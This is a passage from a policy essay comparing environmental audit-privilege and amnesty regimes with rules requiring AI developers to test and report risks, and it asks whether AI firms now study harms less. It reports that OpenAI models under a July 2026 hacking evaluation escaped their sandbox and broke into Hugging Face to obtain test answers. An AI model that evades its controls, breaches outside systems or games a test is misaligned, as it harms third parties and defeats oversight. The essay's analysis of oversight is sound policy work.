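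The EPA paid for the survey but did not design or run it. A bigger problem is that every plant held at least one major environmental permit, and about three-quarters already ran audits, so the laws had little room to raise that share. The laws might matter more to small firms that inspectors seldom visit. Only 41% of the plants contacted took part, and those that did may have been unusually diligent. The figures also count audits but don't measure how thorough they were. A plant might audit every year with or without a privilege, but write more down if it expects the report to stay secret.

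Managers of plants that did not audit often feared creating evidence. In states with neither a law nor a policy, 57% said a very important reason for not auditing was that regulators might obtain the report and use it against them. In states with a protective law the figure was 47%, so many managers either didn't know about the protection or didn't trust it. But only about 200 of the surveyed plants ran no audits, and split among three groups of states, they are too few to draw firm conclusions from the ten-point gap.

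Stafford looked at compliance instead, using government inspection records from 1992 to 2001 for about 9,500 sites that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste. Overall, the federal policy had no statistically significant effect on violations. State privilege laws were linked to fewer violations, as were state self-policing laws, which reduce penalties for disclosed violations and generally don't require an audit.

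Stafford estimated that a typical plant had a 21% chance of a violation in a given year without any of these policies and an 18% chance with the federal policy. Adding a state privilege law lowered it to 15%. Adding immunity as well raised it to 16%, and adding a self-policing law reduced it to 12%.

Stafford suggests that privilege encourages companies to run audits and fix problems before they become violations. The legislatures' survey found no extra audits, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless existing audits became more thorough. Inspectors may instead find fewer violations because they cannot read audit reports. Stafford allowed for lasting differences between states, but a state may have become more lenient in other ways when it passed a privilege law.

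### Serious findings or paperwork?

By early 1999 companies had used the federal policy to disclose violations at more than 1,800 facilities, but that count doesn't measure how serious the violations were. Stafford's main measure doesn't capture seriousness either, because it treats a plant with one missing label the same as a plant that dumped toxic waste. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined cases from 1994 to 1999 and used the fine before any discount to measure seriousness. According to Stafford, they found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations, such as failing to send the EPA a required report, while violations that the agency discovered itself were more serious.

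The policy's terms may explain part of the difference. It excluded violations that caused actual harm, so a company that found it had poisoned a neighbour's well could expect no relief. The incentive to look was therefore weakest for the findings the public most needed. Covering such violations would strengthen the incentive but also reduce the penalties for the worst of them.

Missing reports can leave a lot of pollution unrecorded. In one programme, nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities for unreported releases of toxic chemicals in return for low penalties. They paid about $1.4 million in total, or roughly $2,400 each. According to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*, the companies disclosed 420 million pounds of nitrates that they had not previously reported, and the share of nitrate releases reported rose from 60% to 98%. However, the programme only required companies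 to report pollution, not to study whether it had hurt anyone.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) provides better evidence that self-policing can be sincere. It found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement towards other companies, so closer scrutiny does not seem to explain the improvement. But the companies volunteered, and some may have decided to clean up before they disclosed their violations, so the study doesn't show how a reluctant company would respond to the same offer.

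In a later paper, *Should you turn yourself in?*, Stafford also found that plants that disclosed violations faced fewer inspections afterwards, and that the benefit was larger for plants with poor records. A plant with a serious problem might therefore gain by disclosing a small one. Regulators can limit this by keeping some inspections random, or by checking what else the plant's auditors examined.

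### The 1991 chemical amnesty

In February 1991 the EPA invited companies to search their files for studies they should already have reported under section 8(e), which requires them to disclose substantial chemical risks. Companies had complained that heavy penalties discouraged them from reviewing old studies. The maximum was then $25,000 for each day a report was late, or about $9 million for a year.

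EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered much lower penalties. A company that joined paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million. In return, it gave up its right to a hearing, accepted that each study it submitted was a violation, and agreed that these would count as earlier offences if it broke the reporting rule again. The agency warned that it would actively pursue companies that stayed out. It set a deadline of October 1991, then moved it to 28 February 1992.

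By 1996 the EPA had reached settlements with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The agency's total of section 8(e) notices includes both amnesty submissions and ordinary reports, so it doesn't show how many old studies the amnesty brought in.

The settlements suggest that late reporting was widespread, though much of it may not have been deliberate concealment. The EPA thought some companies had wrongly dismissed tumours or birth defects in animals after weighing them against other evidence. Some companies accused the agency of changing its interpretation of the rule, which the agency denied. The low penalties also gave companies a reason to submit studies they were not sure they had to report. A company that had paid penalties on 167 animal studies had reached the $1 million limit and could submit the rest of its studies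 without paying more.

DuPont took part in the amnesty and settled in 1996, but it did not submit its 1981 results on PFOA in pregnant workers. Reporting them under the amnesty would have cost at most $15,000. DuPont may have thought that no report was due, as it later implied in its defence. But the amnesty also covered only government penalties for late reporting, and DuPont's neighbours could still have used the finding in a lawsuit.

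Unclear terms helped DuPont as well. The EPA had changed the programme through letters, waivers and amendments over five years, and DuPont claimed one of these excused it from reporting contaminated drinking water. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. The EPA then agreed to seek penalties on that charge only for the period before DuPont's 1996 settlement, partly because it feared recovering nothing.

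The agency used a similar approach with Hewlett-Packard, which audited itself under a settlement that capped its liability at $600,000. It submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which would otherwise have led to a million-dollar enforcement action, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. The case also helped persuade the chemical makers' trade association to organise more than 10,000 disclosures, but these concerned a different rule, on export notices.

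An amnesty for old reports doesn't reward companies for running new studies, although the EPA says that many companies that reported a risk later studied it further. An amnesty can lead to new tests if the law already requires them. In Missouri, the EPA found that most rock-crushing businesses had never tested whether their dust emissions were legal. It gave them three months to come forward, and 45 companies with 70 plants did. Stoner and Miller report that these companies paid an average of about $20,000 each and that all of them completed the missing tests.

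### Lenders, hospitals and pilots

US law on lending discrimination protects the results of some tests that banks run on themselves. A bank might send black and white testers with similar finances to ask for the same loan and compare how staff treat them. Since 1996, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has let the bank withhold the results from regulators and people suing it, but if the test shows probable discrimination, the bank must take appropriate corrective action. The privilege doesn't cover the bank's ordinary loan files or an analysis of them. It protects only information that wouldn't exist without the test, so rejected applicants can still use the evidence they would have had if the bank had never run it.

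The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations, which look for patterns in medical errors. Patients can still get their own medical records, so someone who received the wrong drug can prove it, but they may not be able to read the hospital's analysis of why its nurses kept confusing two bottles.

In US aviation, the protection goes mainly to individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential accounts of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. Pilots have less to fear from NASA than from the aviation regulator because NASA does not punish them. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, except for crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The success of aviation reporting is weak evidence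 about whether a company would study a slow-acting harm, because a pilot who reports a near miss already knows that it happened, while the company can still choose not to find out.

### What secrecy costs victims

According to Naymark (1996), prosecutors objected to audit privileges because the privileges would make it harder to show that a company knew about its pollution, and so to prove criminal intent. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, answers that authorities can still prove a violation with evidence they gather independently of the audit.

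This reply works well for a leaking tank, which an inspector can go and look at, but badly for measurements that nobody can repeat. When DuPont's neighbours sued over PFOA in their drinking water, for example, no one could repeat the company's 1987 sampling. If a law keeps such measurements secret as part of an analysis, the neighbours lose the data as well as the opinions drawn from them. A narrower law could shield the auditor's conclusions and recommendations but leave the raw data open. It would also protect the company less, because the data are often what it most fears disclosing.

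The reply also leaves the prosecutors' point about knowledge unanswered. Independent evidence can show that a tank leaked, but it may not show that managers had read about the leak two years earlier and done nothing. Proof that they knew and didn't act matters most for criminal charges and punitive damages. A requirement to correct problems promptly reduces this drawback, because a company that doesn't act on the report loses its protection.

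### Inspectors and repeat offenders

The evidence is better for keeping up inspections than for any other condition. In the legislatures' survey, 90% of auditing plants said a very important reason for their audits was to measure compliance and fix violations before an inspector found them. Only a third said the same of getting lighter inspections or enforcement. *Should you turn yourself in?* also found that frequently inspected plants were more likely to disclose.

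In 1996, the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties to those that audited themselves and warning all of them that inspections would begin in 1997. Twelve mills disclosed violations and had corrected most of them by June 1998. The agency did not send a comparison group the offer without the warning, so we can't tell how much the warning added. A separate study compared companies that used the federal policy with others that could have used it, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to disclose violations.

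Nobody has tested the rule against repeat violations in the same way, but the reason for it is clear from Stafford's model. A company that can confess to the same offence every year will treat the reduced fine as a running cost. The EPA also discourages this by collecting the money a company saved through each violation, provided the agency can calculate the amount. That is much easier for a filter the company never installed than for a safety study it never ran.

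Forcing companies to audit themselves seems to work less well than persuading them to. Jodi Short found that audits imposed in enforcement settlements did not help, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. James Salzman, a law professor who once managed environmental matters for the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, told the magazine that an audit needs the support of senior managers, who are less likely to give it "at gunpoint".

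## What must AI developers report about their own tests?

Most of the American rules on AI testing share a weakness with the old chemical law. They tell a company to report what its tests find but leave it largely free to decide which tests to run. The European Union goes further and requires the tests themselves. These were the main rules in December 2026:

| Rule | Who is covered? | Is a test required? | What triggers a report? | Who sees it? | Maximum penalty |
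|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Only what the company's own framework promises | A model's release, a regular date, or a critical safety incident | The public sees summaries at release; a state office sees the rest | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
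| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The same | As in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | As in California, plus each audit | As in California, plus a redacted audit for the public | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Yes | A release, an official request, or a serious incident | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
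| US testing framework (June 2026) | Developers that agree to take part | Unknown, but officials get access to the model | A planned release | Federal officials | None announced |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | No particular test, but an outside audit | No date set for audit results | Not specified | None |
| Federal Trade Commission orders (September 2025) | Seven chatbot companies | No | The order itself | The agency, which can publish parts | Court enforcement and daily fines |

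### What counts as a risk under the state laws

The three state laws use almost identical definitions. California's law, as quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large ones.

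The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

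Much of the research described so far would therefore fall outside these laws. If a developer found that its chatbot often encouraged distressed teenagers to harm themselves, none of the three laws would normally require it to report this.

### Tests that the company promises to run

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from its own use of the model. The laws don't list any tests that a framework must include.

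Suppose one developer promises to test every new model on 500 expert-written questions about biological weapons and have outsiders check the results. A second promises only to review "relevant evidence" of danger. If both ask 100 questions and skip the outside check, the first has broken the law, but the second may not have. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

New York's wording gives regulators slightly more to enforce. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. New York finished revising the law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and no court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

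When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A company that tests less has fewer results to summarise, but it can't hide the missing tests as easily as a chemical maker could, because readers can compare the summary with the framework and with rivals' reports. If the company materially weakens its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

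Developers can redact the published summaries to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. As in the New Mexico case against Meta, this defence is easier for a company that has no study contradicting its statements, although a court might find it unreasonable to call an untested model safe.

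### Models that only the company uses

Developers often use a powerful model internally before they release it, if they release it at all. The state laws require large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from this internal use, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn about this kind of rule. If a risk assessment triggers the duty to report but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. The frameworks reduce the problem somewhat, because they must describe how the developer assesses risks from internal use. A company that promised monthly tests and ran none would break the law, but it could avoid this by promising less demanding tests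 from the start.

The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the Department of Financial Services in New York and the emergency management agency in Illinois. The public can't obtain them through records requests. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, while the sharing clauses in the California and Illinois laws mention incident reports but not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena object that a state agency may have little power to act on such information, and that this information could matter more to federal officials responsible for national security.

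Confidentiality at the state office also protects companies less than it may seem to. The California and New York laws contain no limited-use protection, so they don't stop an injured person who sues from demanding the same assessment from the company in discovery. A developer could fear such a lawsuit more than anything the state might do with the summary.

Officials can also learn about missing tests from employees. California forbids frontier developers to punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's law has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

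### What the Illinois auditors will check

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its law is the first in the US to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California considered requiring audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that provision to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.

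The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read sensitive papers on its premises and forbid copies or notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

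The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, and assess its internal controls. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised, or that it ran one and left the result out of its published summary. But the law doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

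Under the version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage, a company that fails to have an audit faces the same penalties as for other violations, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small compared with the $500 million revenue threshold, but a published finding of non-compliance could cost a company more than the fine through lost customers and lawsuits.

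### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to public products and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the test answers. At least one of the models was not yet public.

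Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models had caused it. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force by then. It took effect on 1 January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

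It is not clear that the break-in was one. The laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.

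The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so Arnold and Llerena set aside the categories for those harms. The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The incident has to meet all of that category's conditions.

First, it is unclear whether the models were being deceptive. They bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they may have been using every means they could find to solve the task. The public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

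The incident must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was running an evaluation that measured hacking skill on a set task. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had not designed it to test whether the models would escape and attack a real company, so the incident arguably meets this condition.

Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with little damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. California could answer that its definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developers' control, and the incident involved both. OpenAI could reply that the definition also requires a material risk of mass harm, and that almost any improvement in a model's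 abilities raises that risk a little.

A company therefore has to settle several difficult questions before it knows whether the law requires it to report. It may be able to answer some of them, such as whether the models hid their actions, only through the kind of investigation a report is supposed to prompt. A company that doesn't investigate closely could honestly say it had found no deception.

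New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, so their laws would have left the same doubt. They do make it harder to delay a decision, because the 72-hour deadline in both states can start when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't formally decided so. But a developer that rarely reads its models' activity logs will learn fewer of those facts.

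California would have learned very little even from a compulsory report. The state's law requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list questions such a report might not answer, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. New York's regulator can make new rules requiring more information after an incident, but California's law gives its emergency office no comparable power.

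The break-in also shows why a broad duty to report incidents could discourage testing. If OpenAI had not run the evaluation, it would have had nothing to disclose that July, although the same models might have caused trouble later in ordinary use. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception removes part of this problem, because a developer can test whether its model will deceive it without having to report each deception as an incident. But outsiders learn of a worrying result from such a test only if the company includes it in a summary.

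### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. As part of this, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

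The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its definition of a serious incident is also broader and includes a single death and serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Before putting a covered model on the European market, a developer that signs the code sends the AI Office a report with evaluation results and its reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. The developer must usually bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

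The code gives developers between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face break-in fits that category better than anything in California's law, although lawyers could still argue about whether the harm was serious enough.

In Europe, a company that skips testing breaks the law, so it can't avoid trouble by having nothing to report. It could still choose tests that its model is likely to pass, because experts disagree about which methods are state of the art. To check, the AI Office can demand the company's documents and, if those are inadequate, run its own evaluation of the model.

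The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Most of what companies send to the AI Office stays confidential, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

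### The unpublished federal framework

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a way for the US government to check the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Participation is voluntary, and the checks can last up to a month, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). A group led by the National Security Agency got the job of designing the framework (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

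The order gives officials access to the model, which matters more here than access to the developer's research. They can look for dangers the company never studied, so a company that tests less doesn't necessarily keep a problem hidden. It might even be worse off, since officials could find a flaw too late for the company to fix it before the planned release. But a month is a short time to examine a complicated model, and officials may depend on the company to tell them where to look.

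Outsiders can't judge how well this works because the government has kept the framework secret. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) cites an Axios report that the government would not disclose which companies the framework covers, what criteria it uses or how it reaches its conclusions. We therefore don't know whether companies must hand over their own test results. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that some details could help attackers but sees no good reason to hide basic definitions and criteria. In September, a group of advocates made a similar case to the president in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

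It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Londoño notes that the administration used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models. Other developers may conclude that refusing to cooperate is risky, even though the order sets no penalty.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord with the president, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines from a White House statement.

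By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

A company could meet all of these deadlines without running a new test. The commitments don't specify which dangers the internal team must study, and the companies' own standards may largely determine what the auditors check. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so a company that tests less would probably have less to show its auditor and nothing extra to tell the public.

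The accord could become more demanding. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House has considered making it binding. Illinois would also let federal rules replace its own, but only if they require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### The questions for chatbot companies

The Federal Trade Commission's September 2025 orders cover the everyday harms that the state laws leave out. The orders concern chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers, and went to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. The agency asked how the companies test for harm, make money from users' engagement, enforce their age limits, and warn users and parents about risks.

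A company that had tested little would have fewer results to describe, but it would still have to disclose that it had tested little. Any company that ignored the order would risk a court case and daily fines.

The main limitation is that each order requires only one report. A company that responded and later stopped testing its chatbot on teenagers would not have to tell the agency unless asked again.

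## Are AI developers studying harms less, or disclosing more?

The evidence on how AI developers have responded to these pressures is recent and limited. Much of it concerns one company, OpenAI, and most of the rest is lawyers' advice. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has become more careful about what its researchers publish and share, but little suggests that it or its rivals have stopped studying harms.

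### Predictions after the Meta verdicts

In March 2026, just after Meta lost trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles, CNBC reported that the verdicts could discourage AI companies from studying how their products affect people. As Eberly summarises the argument in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, the juries had seen Meta's own surveys and research findings, so managers at AI companies may now be less willing to fund research that could show their products harm users. Researchers cited by CNBC also feared that the companies would focus on technical questions about their models and neglect the effects on people, especially children.

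This was a prediction based on Meta's experience. Eberly gave no example of an AI company that refused or cancelled a study, and the verdicts were at most a week old when CNBC published its report.

Some lawyers drew the opposite lesson. One expected companies to reassess the safety of their platforms and make sure they understood them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026). In *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, Crowell & Moring advised companies to audit their designs for features that claimants might call addictive and to document the safety reasons for their choices. A company could follow that advice without measuring whether its product hurts anyone.

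Damon McCoy, an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, has already cited the company's own tests, in which its AI chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. So Meta was still running tests that could embarrass it. But testers often choose conversations likely to make a model fail, so a high failure rate may reflect a demanding test as well as a dangerous product. A developer worried about jurors could keep testing but write easier questions.

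### Testing AI models under privilege

Lawyers were advising companies to shield AI tests from disclosure well before the Meta verdicts. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, discusses red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into giving harmful or illegal answers. Good red teaming produces many documents, and they warn that the prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason not to create them.

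Eichen and colleagues suggest running two separate sets of tests. One team checks how well the model performs. Another, directed by lawyers and preferably hired by an outside law firm, looks for answers that could make the company liable. They took the idea from the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach and persuaded a court that the one its lawyers directed was privileged. When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had decided whether privilege covers red teaming, and they warned that their approach might fail.

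The advice from Eichen and colleagues also discourages publication. Suppose a law firm runs 1,000 test conversations posing as distressed teenagers, and the chatbot answers badly in 50. If the developer publishes the 95% success rate, a court may decide that fairness requires handing over the 50 failures too. They say the safest course is to disclose nothing from these tests to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure as minimal and general as possible. They also recommend showing the results to very few employees.

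Newer advice is similar. Mondaq's *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* notes that state laws increasingly require AI risk assessments, and warns that opponents can obtain any assessment a company does without its lawyers. It recommends doing at least the legal analysis under privilege.

Such advice doesn't show how many developers follow it, and lawyers may join in testing for reasons other than secrecy. The law firm DLA Piper says in *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) that its lawyers have tested AI tools for large companies, including chatbots for patients and doctors. It argues that technical staff often can't foresee legal problems, and it doesn't mention privilege. It also found that many organisations tested late, sometimes because business teams wanted a project to gain momentum before lawyers got involved. Deadlines and budgets can therefore limit testing even at companies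 that aren't worried about lawsuits.

### What OpenAI published during the lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, they said the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. They therefore criticised OpenAI both for what it knew and for how little it had tested.

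Two months later, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* said its reporter knew of no other AI company of that size that had shared such data before.

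OpenAI warned that these estimates could change a lot because the conversations are rare. Suppose 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

The estimates measure distress among users, which ChatGPT may not have caused. Windows Central described the 560,000 people as turning to the chatbot for mental health help, although someone with signs of mania could be asking it about anything. Meta's data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company should keep its studies private because he feared this kind of misreading. But OpenAI published its definitions and caveats with the numbers, so readers can correct the mistake.

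Some of the test results could help people suing the company. OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations scored the August version of GPT-5 at 27% compliance with the company's standards and the updated model at 92%. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI made the tests hard by building them around cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a supplement to the safety document it published with the model.

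OpenAI released the poor scores alongside much better ones, which made them less embarrassing. It also said that undesirable answers in real conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%, but didn't publish the starting rate. If ChatGPT had been giving bad answers to one in ten of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week, a 65% reduction would still leave 42,000 people getting them. If it had been one in a hundred, 4,200 would remain.

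The lawsuits may even have encouraged OpenAI to publish, since a company accused of ignoring a danger benefits from showing that it has measured and reduced that danger. Six weeks earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had also ordered OpenAI to explain its testing, so officials might have learned some of this anyway.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had caused the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI may have expected outsiders to trace it to OpenAI anyway. But it then brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). After a separate outside review that year, OpenAI widened its monitoring of its models.

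Publishing research can create legal risks. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, accusing it of practising law without a licence after ChatGPT told a woman that her lawyer's advice was wrong. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses the case and argues that OpenAI's published research on why models make things up shows that the company could foresee such failures. OpenAI could answer that publishing a model's limits warns people about them. If courts reject that answer, developers will have less reason to publish.

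### Disputes over what researchers may share

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on a WIRED article. WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings, such as evidence that AI might replace jobs, and that at least one other team member had left. OpenAI denied the accusation.

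Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's head of economic research reported to the executive in charge of global affairs, and that the team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work, which is some evidence against the idea that it wants only advocacy.

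Concern about politics and public opinion is a more plausible explanation for this dispute than fear of lawsuits, because people who lose their jobs to AI would struggle to sue the company that made it. OpenAI's prominence was already affecting its research in 2024, when Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left partly to have more freedom to publish. He said the company's outputs were now reviewed from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about.

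By 2 October 2026, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing sensitive information. Some of it might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

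The researchers disagree. Chan reports that Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

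OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which policies they broke, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the company had good grounds, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to outside investigators. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. However, neither side says a study was cancelled, and METR published a detailed report on the break-in before the dismissals became public.

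### Why AI developers may not follow Meta

An AI developer needs many of its safety tests to build its product, whereas Meta could sell advertisements without knowing how Instagram affected teenagers. OpenAI describes a cycle in which it defines a harm, measures it, checks its approach with outside experts, retrains the model and measures again. Without the measurements, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the retraining had worked.

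Developers also need test results to sell their models. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot may face lawsuits over the chatbot's answers, so it has a reason to ask how the underlying model performed in tests. DLA Piper found that small changes to an AI system can weaken its safeguards, so a careful customer would want new results after each update. If one developer can show good results, customers have more reason to suspect that silent rivals have bad ones, as in Grossman's model.

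Researchers who dislike a company's limits on publication can often find similar work elsewhere. Cunningham, for instance, moved to METR. Outside testers can also discover some failures, so a developer gains less by staying ignorant of them. Companies whose leaders have often warned of catastrophe would have trouble claiming ignorance anyway, and Olson expects those warnings to feature in future lawsuits.

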